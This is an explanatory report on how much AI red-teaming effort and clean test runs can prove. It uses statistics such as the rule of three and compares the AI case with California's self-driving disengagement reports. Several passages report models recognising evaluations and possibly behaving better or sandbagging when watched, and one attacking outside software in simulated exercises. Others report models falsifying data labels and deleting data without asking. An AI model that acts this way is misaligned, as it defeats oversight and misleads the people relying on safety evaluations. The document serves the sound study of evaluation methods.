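Effort figures meet the same two conditions less well than success rates do. A success rate estimates something about the product, while an hour count at best estimates how thoroughly the vendor searched.

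Comparing two vendors' testing hours makes sense only if both looked for the same kinds of failure in the same kind of system, with similar access. Hours are also a valid measure only if more hours mean more searching, which is untrue when testers spend the extra time sending near-copies of earlier prompts or filling in forms.

Repetition distorts effort figures too. A vendor that sends each request 100 times has 100 times the testing volume of a vendor that sends the same requests once, but it covers no additional requests. If it counts a request as a failure when any try produces an unsafe response, the repetition will also make its product look less safe.

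Red teaming is still useful despite these limits. Chouldechova and colleagues exclude from their criticism tests that aim only to show that a failure can happen. One working jailbreak is a real finding however many hours it took, and an engineer can fix it without knowing the success rate.

### The effect of instructions

Two teams with the same model, time and tools may still find different things because their instructions differ. Feffer and colleagues identified thirteen ways instructions varied across the 228 exercises and methods they reviewed. Some instructions named a single risk, while one was just to "make the AI behave badly".

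The researchers simulated 22,500 attacks, changing only the instructions. They started with five real sets of instructions, from Anthropic, Meta, UK AISI, Gray Swan and the Korean university KAIST. A model rewrote each set for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, giving 45 versions, and then wrote the attacks. Of the attacks, 20,812 gave usable results.

| Feature of the instructions | Attack success rate |
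|---|---|
| Examples of attacks or harms | 21.7% with examples, 14.4% without |
| Definition of harm | 15.1% with a definition, 18.7% without |
| Length | 18.0% for short, 14.9% for medium, 19.2% for long |
| Detail about the harm | 18.3% for a broad category, 16.1% for a subcategory, 17.3% for a specific harm |

Feffer and colleagues also compared these choices with the choice of target model. A typical change in the kind of harm named in the instructions multiplied the odds of a successful attack by about 1.24, and a typical change of target model multiplied them by about 1.31. These changes would raise a 17% success rate to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The kind of harm named therefore mattered nearly as much as the target model. A vendor that reports few failures may have a safe model or unproductive instructions, and its testing volume would be the same in both cases.

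The evidence is better for the effects of the kind of harm and the level of detail, which the researchers deliberately varied, than for the effects of examples and definitions. Examples and definitions came with the five original sets, so some other feature of those sets could explain the differences. The main runs used one small attacking model, five openly available targets and a single judge, though the main patterns also appeared when a leading commercial model served as attacker or target.

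The simulation included no human testers, who can ask what a vague instruction means or fall back on experience, so the size of the effect on human teams is unknown. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists instructions, who is on the team, and the number of attack rounds among the things that can significantly change red-teaming results.

### Human hours and machine hours

Converting machine hours into human hours would require a stable conversion rate, and the evidence suggests that there isn't one. OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (July 2026) reports that the company's automated attacker succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios, while human red-teamers succeeded in 13% of the same scenarios.

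Neither percentage is a rate per hour, so they don't show that GPT-Red is worth six or seven people. The human attacks came from the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, whose participants varied widely in skill and chose which models and scenarios to attack. GPT-5.1 was added late and received fewer attempts than the other models. GPT-Red was a specialised model, and OpenAI had used about as much computing to train it as for the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. Wallace and colleagues caution that GPT-Red isn't better than people in every respect, since people may think of new scenarios or kinds of attack that it misses.

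An earlier comparison, in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), had the opposite result. At least one person succeeded in each of 29 scenarios, while an automated search with up to 800 queries per scenario succeeded in 69% of them. The comparison favored the humans, because hundreds of people could try a scenario and the search had only one run. Among the three people who tried all 29 scenarios, the best succeeded in 75% and the other two did worse than the search. How much automated testing is equivalent to a given amount of human testing therefore depends on which people and which automated method are compared, and on whether the people are counted separately or together.

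Humans and machines also find different things. *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) covers the related job of finding security flaws in a computer network. One AI agent, which cost $18.21 an hour to run, found a flaw in an old server that every human missed because modern browsers refused to load the server's page. But the agent raised more false alarms than the professionals did, and it missed a more serious flaw elsewhere because it moved on too quickly. A hundred more hours of agent testing would not necessarily find what a person could find by spending one more hour on the same system.

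Even two AI models can differ in how much they find with more testing. OpenAI gave GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 the same tools and ten data-theft scenarios. They made similar progress on the easier scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding new attacks. After that point, giving GPT-5.5 more computing increased its testing volume but produced little further progress.

Machines can also run tests far faster than people can. *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) reports that its automated system ran 7,727 trials on 68 harmful goals in about three hours.

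### What volume can still show

Testing volume is more informative when it is very low, because a high total guarantees little about how thorough the testing was, but a low one limits how much testing can have taken place. If a vendor reports 40 hours of human testing across ten areas of risk, its testers had an average of four hours for each, which is too little to search a complicated product thoroughly, however skilled they were.

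There is also evidence that more attempts find more failures. In the competition that Dziemian and colleagues analysed, the number of successful attacks on each model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, without levelling off. This was true even for Claude Opus 4.5, the most resistant model, where about one attempt in 200 succeeded. A vendor that made only 100 similar attempts on that model would probably have found no failures. Some later successes reused earlier ideas, though, so the number of distinct weaknesses may have grown more slowly.

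A low figure is a reason to ask the vendor questions before drawing a conclusion. The vendor may have counted only part of its work, as OpenAI did with its GPU hours for GPT-6 Astra, or relied on tests from an earlier model. But if the vendor has no explanation, a buyer has good reason to doubt that it tested the model thoroughly.

A vendor's figures can also be compared over time if its testing and counting methods stay the same. If the same team tests each release of a product in the same way, a fall from 4,000 hours to 400 is a real cut in effort. A fixed method also makes changes in the results easier to interpret. OpenAI ran GPT-Red against successive models and found that its attacks succeeded less and less often, with a success rate below 4% against GPT-5.6 in one set of scenarios. However, OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6 on GPT-Red's attacks, so some of the improvement may be specific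 to that attacker.

Small changes in method can make such a series harder to interpret. Franco tested Fable 5 and its successor, Fable 5.1, with the same requests and panel of judges, but switched to a newer attacking model between the two rounds. The success rate across two kinds of attack rose from 2.7% to 8.2%, which suggests that Fable 5.1 was easier to break, though some of the increase may have come from a better attacker.

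## How much does a large number of clean tests prove?

A clean test is one in which the product did nothing unsafe. System cards sometimes report long runs of clean tests. For example, none of the 2,000 submissions to Anthropic's private bounty for Fable 5 succeeded. A run that long can be strong evidence against common failures but almost no evidence against rare ones.

### The rule of three

Suppose a product fails on a fixed share p of requests, and a tester sends it n requests. The tests are independent, meaning that the result of one does not change the chance of failure on another. Each request has a 1 − p chance of passing, so the chance that all n pass is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 1%, 1,000 tests will almost never all pass.

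After a clean run, the tester doesn't know p but can ask how high it could be before the result becomes implausible. Statisticians usually draw that line at a 5% chance, which gives the equation

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides turns this into n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), and ln(0.05) is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p. The equation then becomes −np ≈ −3, or

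p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent tests without a failure. Medical researchers use the same reasoning to set minimum patient numbers, and safety researchers have used it to estimate how far self-driving cars would have to drive to demonstrate their safety.

If a product passes all 1,000 of its tests, the 95% upper bound on its failure rate is 0.3%. This means that a product failing more often than that would have had less than a 5% chance of passing them all. The true rate may be far lower, or even zero. But at a rate of 0.3%, a product that handles 100 million requests a day would fail 300,000 times a day.

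| Clean independent tests | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures a day the bound allows, at 100 million requests |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 3,000 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The tester would need 300 million clean tests to lower the bound to one failure a day. The product's users send that many requests in three days.

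For example, OpenAI ran a simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks for GPT-6 Astra. A monitoring model graded any misbehaviour from 0 to 4. It flagged 34 tasks at level 3, which covers actions such as deleting stored data without asking, and none at level 4, which covers misbehaviour that forms part of a broader plan. By the rule of three, those results are compatible with a level 4 rate of up to about one task in 18,000. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a note that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

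### Weighing a clean record against a failure

The rule of three gives an upper limit on the failure rate, but a regulator or buyer may also want to know how much a clean record should change their mind. Bandana Kaur of APIsec Research Labs gives a way to calculate this in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (July 2026). The method compares the possibility that the product fails at an unacceptable rate p with the possibility that it fails at an acceptable rate q. In Kaur's main examples, q is half of p.

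The likelihood ratio of a clean result is the chance of getting it from the unacceptable product, divided by the chance of getting it from the acceptable one:

likelihood ratio = [(1 − p) / (1 − q)]ⁿ

A ratio of 1 means the clean run is no evidence either way. The closer the ratio is to 0, the more strongly the clean run favours the product being acceptable. Multiplying the earlier odds that the product is unacceptable by the ratio gives the updated odds.

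Kaur works through an example with 520 prompts, the size of the AdvBench test set. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean run has a likelihood ratio of 0.07, so someone who began at even odds should lower the probability that the product is unacceptable from 50% to about 7%. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, the same clean run has a ratio of 0.77, and that person should lower the probability to only about 44%.

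The formula can also be turned round to give the number of clean tests needed to cut the odds by a chosen factor F:

n ≥ ln F / ln[(1 − q) / (1 − p)] ≈ ln F / (p − q)

| Unacceptable rate | Clean tests for a tenfold cut | Clean tests for a hundredfold cut |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 458 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 4,602 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 46,049 | 92,097 |

How far the tests should cut the odds that a product is unsafe depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. A regulator who starts at even odds and thinks releasing an unsafe product is 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one needs a hundredfold cut.

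No vendor can run unlimited tests, so there is a limit to what a clean result can prove. Kaur calls this limit the evidential ceiling, the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. If the unacceptable rate is below about one in 70,000, a clean run of 100,000 independent tests cannot halve the odds. Rescoring or combining the same results afterwards cannot raise the ceiling. A stricter judge may help, because counting borderline answers as failures makes failures more common and so easier to detect. Kaur does not claim that the unacceptable rate for any particular danger, such as help with biological weapons, is that low, because nobody has good estimates of those rates.

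A single failure is stronger evidence than a clean run only when failures are rare. Suppose that one of the 520 prompts produces a failure. If the unacceptable rate is 0.1%, that result raises the odds that the product is unacceptable by a factor of 1.54, whereas a clean run would have lowered them by a factor of 1.3. If the unacceptable rate is 1%, a clean run lowers the odds almost fourteenfold. Even a run with one failure lowers them about sevenfold, because a product that failed 1% of the time should have failed about five times.

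A clean run and a single failure carry equal weight when the unacceptable failure rate is about 0.7 divided by the number of tests, or 0.13% for 520 tests. If the unacceptable rate is lower than that, one failure outweighs a clean run. A failure that testers can reproduce also proves that the product can fail in that way, and no number of clean tests can disprove this.

### Why a sharper test beats a larger one

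The same formula applies to red teaming if p is the chance that a whole campaign succeeds against an unacceptable product and q is the chance that it succeeds against an acceptable one. In Kaur's example, p is 0.9 and q is 0.1. If the campaign finds nothing, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, so the odds that the product is unacceptable fall ninefold. Kaur measures this in bits, where each bit halves the odds, so a ninefold fall is 3.17 bits. Getting as much evidence from a fixed set of prompts would take about 4,400 clean results if each prompt had a 0.1% chance of exposing the unacceptable product and a 0.05% chance of exposing the acceptable one.

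Kaur chose these rates to show how the formula behaves, and they do not describe any real red team. The example still shows why one vendor could learn more from a single excellent test than another could from thousands of weak ones.

A high success rate does not make a test excellent in this sense. If a campaign succeeds 90% of the time against unacceptable products and 85% of the time against acceptable ones, five separate campaigns that find nothing provide less evidence than one excellent campaign that finds nothing. If the two rates are equal, finding nothing provides no evidence.

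Testers can estimate the first rate by attacking a model known to have the flaw, called a positive control. According to Kaur, AI companies routinely build such models but almost never publish how often their testers succeed against them. Without that figure, readers cannot tell how much a result of "no jailbreak found" proves. The second rate is harder to estimate because testers need a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

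Adaptive attacks also change what counts as one test. An expert who sends 100 prompts, choosing each based on the last answer, has run one trial in Kaur's terms, because the attempts depend on each other. Treating all 2,000 submissions to Anthropic's private bounty as separate tests would give an upper bound of 0.15%. If 50 people had made those submissions, each working alone, the rule of three would put the bound at about 6%, and it would apply to the chance that another person of similar skill succeeds. Anthropic did not publish the number of participants, so readers can't calculate the actual bound.

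### Tests that repeat each other

Results from fixed prompts can depend on each other too. A vendor might write 100 templates and have a program fill in each one with 1,000 different names, places or products. If the model handles one prompt from a template safely, it will probably handle the next one safely, so the next result adds little evidence.

Survey statisticians have the same problem when they interview several people from one household, and they correct for it with the design effect:

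design effect = 1 + (m − 1)r

Here m is the number of prompts per template, and r is the correlation between results within a template. r is 0 if the results are independent and 1 if every prompt from a template gives the same result. Dividing the total number of prompts by the design effect gives the number of independent tests that would provide about as much evidence.

With 100,000 prompts from 100 templates and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 999 × 0.5, or 500.5. The 100,000 prompts therefore provide about as much information as 200 independent tests. In the table, the correlation stays at 0.5 and the other numbers vary.

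| Prompts | Templates | Equivalent independent tests | Approximate upper bound after a clean run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.003% |
| 100,000 | 1,000 | 1,980 | 0.15% |
| 100,000 | 100 | 200 | 1.5% |
| 1,000,000 | 100 | 200 | 1.5% |

Increasing the number of prompts from 100,000 to a million adds almost nothing if the templates stay the same, while writing 900 more templates makes the evidence about ten times as strong. These bounds are rough because the design effect corrects for how much an average varies, which doesn't exactly describe the chance of a clean run. Kaur recommends a fuller model that lets the failure rate differ between templates. Under both methods, dependence between prompts weakens the evidence from a clean result.

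Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deception, gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated research task in which it could falsify data. OpenAI reports no false labels in 20,000 runs where the instructions explained the harm that bad data would do. For that task with those instructions, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.015% on the rate of false labels. The runs are closer to a single test of whether the model is dishonest in other kinds of work, because they all repeat one scenario.

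Readers can rarely make these corrections from published figures. Kaur cites Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, an older model that gave harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, but did not report how many of those were harmful. Readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that drew harmful responses, but not the share of responses that were harmful, which is closer to what users experience. In nine disclosures from leading AI companies, Kaur found only one measure of harm with exact numbers of both failures and tests. None of the nine described how far the tests depended on each other.

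### Prompts unlike real use

A clean test run is evidence only about requests like the ones in the test. Suppose a product fails on every request in Welsh and on nothing else. A million English prompts will produce no failures, but a company that deploys the product to Welsh speakers will see it fail often. No formula can correct for this unless the tester knows how the test prompts relate to real requests.

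Kaur compared AdvBench and HarmBench, another widely used set of harmful requests, with 9,089 real requests from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Prompts within the test sets were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real requests. This is a reason to doubt that the test sets predict failures in everyday use, but it doesn't show that they are bad tests of deliberate misuse, because most real users are not attackers. Comparing the test sets with real attacks would be more relevant, but Kaur knows of no large public collection of them.

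Unrepresentative prompts can also make a product look worse than it is. OpenAI built many of its tests for GPT-6 Astra from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average use. A clean run on prompts like these would be more reassuring than one on easy prompts. Vendors can estimate everyday failure rates more accurately by sampling real conversations.

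### Models that recognise tests

Even realistic and varied tests can mislead if the model recognises them. Suppose a model always behaves well when it recognises a test, and otherwise behaves as it would with real users. Only the unrecognised tests provide evidence about real use. If the model recognises half of 1,000 tests, a clean run supports an upper bound of 0.6% on the failure rate instead of 0.3%. If it recognises all of them, the run will be clean whether or not the model is safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1.

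Digital Today reported in June 2026 that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's existing tests as tests 99.72% of the time, missing only about three in every 1,000. It also reported that the rate was much lower when the tests replayed realistic use.

Running more tests of the same kind does not solve this problem. If a single classification, "this is a test", changes all of the model's behaviour, the results depend on each other as if every test had come from the same template.

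Most published measurements count how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning. A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic looked for signs of this in the internal activity of Claude Mythos Preview, a model it described in an April 2026 system card. According to hugobowne's *Evaluation Awareness*, these signs appeared without any mention of a test in 6.5% of the model's turns, while the model mentioned one in only 1.1%. Counting mentions alone would have missed most of the awareness that Anthropic detected.

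| Model | Where | Rate of evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's main behaviour tests | About 29% of transcripts, from internal activity |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7%, from written reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1%, from written reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6%, from written reasoning |
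| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 2.8%, from written reasoning |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's simulated coding tasks | 9.6%, from written reasoning |
| Several models | The real coding work behind that simulation | 0.76%, from written reasoning |

Apollo had three days to test GPT-6 Astra. It concluded that, given the short time and the high rates of awareness, the low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. That conclusion applies to the 20,000 runs without a false label. The newer GPT-6.2 Astra showed even more signs of awareness, according to its OpenAI card, quoted by thezvi.

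Awareness of being tested matters only if it changes behaviour, and the evidence suggests that it does to some extent. Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested* reports that misbehaviour increased in some cases when Anthropic suppressed the model's internal signs of awareness in 2025. The model still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models, so awareness explained only part of its improvement. In OpenAI's simulated coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra had about 57% fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol even after OpenAI excluded every case in which either model mentioned being tested. This makes it less likely that awareness explains the improvement, but OpenAI could not exclude cases in which a model recognised the test without saying so.

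The bias can also work against the vendor. In UK AISI's simulated cybersecurity exercises, GPT-6 Astra sometimes attacked outside software projects that were not part of the task. In its reasoning, the model often considered that the environment might be simulated. If it attacked only because it had correctly concluded that nothing was real, the test overstated the danger. On tests of dangerous abilities, though, a model that recognises the test might do worse on purpose, which would make it look safer than it is. Mowshowitz suspects this happened in some of GPT-6.2 Astra's biology tests, but his evidence is mainly that different testers reached conflicting results.

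There is no accepted way to discount a number of tests based on an awareness rate. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which covers 37 openly available models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which form of awareness the researchers measured. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) finds that different ways of thinking about a test affect behaviour differently, so a single overall rate hides those differences. A vendor can at least measure which of its sets of tests are easiest to recognise, using the open tool that Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) provide in *EvalDetectBench*.

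### What modest samples can show

For common failures, a few hundred good tests are enough. A product that fails on 1% of requests has less than a 5% chance of passing 299 independent tests, and seven of the eight test sets that Kaur examined are at least that large. If the prompts are varied and resemble the requests that matter, a vendor with 299 clean results can fairly say that the failure rate is probably below 1%. Kaur notes that a vendor could publish such a bound without extra work, because it already has the numbers.

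Apollo's test for falsified data shows why rare failures take more runs to find than common ones. GPT-5.6 Sol falsified labels in 36 of 100 runs, so 100 runs were enough to expose the problem. Without the explanation of the harm, GPT-6 Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had about an 84% chance of finding no false labels.

Comparing two products takes far more tests than setting an upper limit on one product's failure rate. A tester needs about 3,700 independent prompts per product to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between failure rates of 1% and 0.5%. With 520 prompts each, the chance is about 23%. Rarer failures are even harder to compare. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, there is a 46% chance that both products will pass all 520 tests, even though one fails twice as often as the other.

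## What did comparing self-driving test mileage show?

For more than a decade, California required companies testing self-driving cars on its public roads to report how far the cars drove and how often a human took over. Journalists and campaigners used the two numbers to rank the companies. The state had not designed the numbers for ranking, and in 2026 it dropped the takeover count from its rules.

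### Miles per disengagement

During testing, a trained safety driver usually sits behind the wheel. When the driver takes control or the car hands it back, the automated mode switches off, which engineers call a disengagement. From 2014, the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) required an annual report of test miles and disengagements. The California Code of Regulations' *Reporting Disengagement of Autonomous Mode* counted a disengagement only if the technology had failed or if safe driving required the human to take over.

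Dividing miles driven by disengagements gives the average distance between disengagements, and a longer distance makes a car look safer. MacRumors' *Apple Reports Self-Driving Car Disengagements to DMV, Earns Worst Rank* (2019) compared Apple's 871.65 disengagements per 1,000 miles with 0.09 for Waymo, the self-driving company that grew out of Google. Apple's cars averaged about 1.1 miles between disengagements and Waymo's about 11,000, which made Waymo look almost 10,000 times better.

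Waymo (2019) announced that its disengagement rate had halved in a year while its California test mileage had more than tripled to 1.2 million miles. In the same post, it warned that disengagements would occur whenever it moved into new territory, and called them a good thing because each one exposed a problem to fix.

The DMV wanted the reports so it could supervise individual companies. Its *Initial Statement of Reasons* (2017) proposed asking for more detail on each disengagement, such as its cause, who initiated it, and what kind of incident the driver had prevented. The DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test Miles* (2026) states that the reports are "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

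People compared the companies anyway because they had little other information. Fenwick's *Autonomous vehicle reporting data is driving AV innovation right off the road* points out that other states required almost no reporting, so the public often treated California's reports as its only source.

### Two companies, two ways of counting

Apple's full report explained part of the gap the day after the company came last. According to MacRumors' *Apple's Self-Driving Car Performance May Not Be So Bad After All* (2019), Apple's cars drove 24,604 miles between April 2017 and June 2018. Drivers took over 40,198 times and the software handed back control 36,359 times, or about three disengagements per mile in total.

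In July 2018, Apple began reporting only "important disengagements", those that might have led to a safety-related event or a traffic violation. It had 28 of these in 56,135 miles, or one every 2,005 miles. Most of the 6,000-fold change must come from the new definition, though the cars may also have improved that summer. The 1.1-mile figure covered the year to November 2018, so it apparently combined months that Apple had counted differently.

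Waymo had been filtering its disengagements for longer. Waymo (2016) told the DMV that its cars switched out of automated mode many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons such as making the ride more comfortable. It reported 124 disengagements in 635,868 miles, or one every 5,100 miles. If it had reported 10,000, the rate would have been one every 64 miles.

Waymo's engineers judged whether a driver's takeover had mattered for safety by replaying it in a simulator and predicting what the car would have done on its own. The company's count of safety-related takeovers therefore depended partly on its own model of how its car and other road users would behave.

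Waymo's cars were very probably better than Apple's, which Apple said could not handle all conditions. But nobody could work out from the reports how much better they were.

The DMV gave conflicting accounts of what companies had to report. In its filing, Waymo quotes the department as saying that it had worded the definition to exclude "each common or routine disengagement". But in its *Final Statement of Reasons* for the 2026 rules, the department described the old requirement as covering any deactivation, including routine ones.

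### Easy miles and late takeovers

The test miles also differed in difficulty. Waymo drove most of its 2016 test miles on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, which are less busy than central San Francisco. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor quoted in Stanford CIS's *Everyone hates California's self-driving car reports*, called comparing companies' disengagement rates "worse than meaningless" because of the incentives it created. A company could improve its rate by driving easy freeway miles in California and doing its real testing in another state.

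Kyle Vogt, co-founder of the self-driving company Cruise, made a similar complaint. Jalopnik's *Cruise CTO Says Safety Reporting For Self-Driving Cars Is Broken* reports his view that, to limit disengagements, companies chose demonstration routes with few cyclists or pedestrians and restricted the manoeuvres their cars attempted. He added that Cruise's drivers sometimes took over out of courtesy to other road users, or out of caution when the car could have handled the situation.

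Ranking companies by disengagements penalises caution. A company looks better if its safety drivers wait to see whether the car copes instead of taking over at the first sign of trouble, but waiting puts people at more risk.

Apple (2017) asked the DMV to revise the definition two years before it ranked last. It argued that the definition's subjective elements led companies to report inconsistently, and that the resulting media coverage confused the public. It proposed counting only unexpected events in which the driver had to take control to prevent a crash or traffic violation. Takeovers at the driver's discretion would not count, even when another vehicle seemed to be approaching too fast.

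Apple also wanted to stop describing the incident each takeover had prevented, because this required speculation. But its own definition required the same speculation, since someone would have to decide whether a crash or violation would have happened without the takeover.

The rankings continued until the last reports under the old rules. This one uses figures for the year to November 2025 from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go 700 Miles*, published by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog:

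| Company | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 |

Zoox's figure is three times Waymo's, a gap too large to be chance, but this doesn't show that Zoox's car was safer, because the two companies may have driven on different roads or counted disengagements differently. The table also leaves out Waymo's commercial service, since companies did not have to report disengagements once they were operating under a deployment permit.

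### RAND's 275 million miles

Even with a perfect definition and identical roads, test driving could not have shown that the cars were safe enough to release. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel without a death to show that they were no deadlier than human drivers. Americans had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. By the rule of three, the cars would have to travel three times the average distance between those deaths, or about 275 million miles, without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher.

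A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's fleet had driven 1.3 million miles in automated mode by the end of 2015.

A test fleet would need to drive about 8.8 billion miles, which would take roughly 400 years, to estimate a death rate similar to that of human drivers to within 20%. Injuries are more common than deaths, so a few million miles without one would be enough to show an acceptable injury rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers could not "drive their way to safety" and would need other kinds of evidence.

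The calculation treats every mile as an equal test of the same car, but companies update their software and move to new cities. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2025), a mailing-list exchange, Phil Koopman, who studies the safety of autonomous vehicles, called the RAND paper dated and wrote that later work had explored the limits of using such a calculation to conclude that a vehicle is acceptably safe. These objections further weaken the case for relying on test mileage.

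### Counting crashes instead

Researchers can now compare outcomes, measured as crashes per mile on public roads, instead of takeovers during testing. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), requires operators of automated vehicles to report crashes under an order it first issued in 2021. The order covers even contact that causes only minor damage, and NHTSA can investigate companies whose reports look inconsistent.

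Waymo uses these reports to compare its cars with human drivers. By June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in five metropolitan areas. To estimate human crash rates, its researchers used police crash records and mileage for passenger vehicles in the same areas, leaving out freeways. They gave more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most. They also raised the human injury rate because many people never report minor injuries to the police, using a national estimate that 32% of injury crashes go unreported.

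| Area | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Human injury crashes per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All areas | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

Human drivers had more than three times as many injury crashes per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A company that drove only in Phoenix could therefore look much safer than one that drove only in San Francisco, even if its cars were no better. The disengagement rankings did not adjust for this difference.

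Waymo's advantage also depends on the type of crash. At intersections, its cars had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles, where human drivers would have had about 404. The gap was much smaller for rear-end crashes, at 88 against 169. For head-on crashes in which an airbag went off, the difference was too small to rule out chance.

Waymo reports 95% fewer crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, or about 3 instead of 58. This is strong evidence about deaths and serious injuries combined, but much weaker evidence about deaths alone, because human drivers would have caused only about three deaths over the same distance at the rate Kalra and Paddock used. Waymo has also come close to RAND's 275 million miles only by carrying passengers, long after anyone had to decide whether to allow it on the road.

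### Doubts about Waymo's figures

Waymo produces these comparisons itself and chooses which results to emphasise. It redesigned its safety website to focus on the most severe crashes (Waymo, 2025), which is reasonable because 41% of its reported crashes with vehicles or objects changed the speed of the vehicles involved by less than 1 mph. Waymo also publishes the ID numbers of the federal reports behind its results, so outside researchers can repeat the analysis.

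The correction for unreported injuries is uncertain, because the share that goes unreported may differ between cities. Even without the correction, Waymo's injury rate would still be about three-quarters lower than the rate for human drivers.

Choosing which drivers to compare the cars with is harder. The human average includes people who are drunk or exhausted, and Kalra and Paddock cite figures that link drunk driving to 41% of fatal crashes. Waymo's lead over sober, alert drivers is probably smaller than its lead over the average driver, though alcohol may matter less in the minor injury crashes that make up most of Waymo's comparison.

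Quartz (2026) reported analysts' objection that Waymo's cars drive only on urban roads the company has already mapped. The results therefore provide little evidence about rural roads or unfamiliar cities. They also provide no evidence about other companies' cars, since Waymo compares its cars only with human drivers.

Hawkins reported in *Waymo hits 170 million miles while avoiding serious mayhem* that some safety advocates consider the data incomplete. Bloomberg's *Are Autonomous Vehicles Safer Than Human Drivers?* (2026) argued that nobody yet knows whether self-driving cars in general are safer than human drivers, and described what happened to Cruise. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian, who landed under a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi then dragged her 20 feet as it drove to the kerb. California regulators fined Cruise after concluding that it had not been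 fully truthful about the crash, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, closed it in December 2024.

In a Sherwood News ranking of miles driven per disengagement, Cruise and Waymo were far ahead of everyone else, at almost 30,000 each. One terrible crash doesn't prove that Cruise's cars were worse than its rivals'. But a count of takeovers by safety drivers could not have shown how a car with nobody at the wheel would behave after a collision, or how honestly the company would report it.

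### What California collects now

California adopted new rules in April 2026. The DMV removed the disengagement report because it "did not provide meaningful safety insights". Its *Order to Adopt* lists what companies must report instead:

- system failures that made a test driver take over
- driverless cars that get stuck in traffic
- hard braking on roads with a speed limit of 35 mph or more
- miles driven in automated mode
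- the full crash reports that companies send to NHTSA

Police can also issue a notice when a self-driving car appears to break a traffic law, and the company must pass it on to the DMV.

The report on system failures is the closest replacement for the old report, and companies asked for it so that they would not have to report routine takeovers. They must now report every such failure, whatever a simulation predicts would have happened, but they still have to judge whether a malfunction caused the takeover. Hard braking leaves less room for judgement because the rules define it by how sharply the car slows and for how long.

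California still uses test mileage, but as a minimum requirement. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) says companies must complete 50,000 miles for light vehicles, or 500,000 for heavy ones, in each phase of testing. A company must also submit a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that its vehicle is safe enough. The mileage alone would prove little about safety because, by the rule of three, 50,000 miles without a crash are compatible with a crash rate about 30 times the US rate of reported crashes in the RAND study.

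### What carries over to AI testing

AI vendors also decide what counts as a failure, and changing the definition can improve their figures, as it did Apple's. For example, OpenAI used different criteria for a universal jailbreak in its July and September 2026 system cards. California's hard-braking rule suggests that this problem could be partly solved if someone other than the vendor set a threshold that leaves little to interpretation.

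If buyers ranked AI vendors by hours of testing per jailbreak found, the incentives would be similar too. A vendor could climb the ranking by hiring weak testers or giving them topics the model handles easily, just as a car company could improve its numbers by driving on empty freeways. Testers who found many jailbreaks would lower their employer's ranking, as would safety drivers who took over early.

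Other parts of the self-driving precedent apply less well to AI vendors. A crash usually leaves damage and witnesses, and police records of crashes by human drivers allow a comparison. An AI vendor may never learn that someone followed its product's bad medical advice, and there is no similar record of how often human advisers give bad advice.

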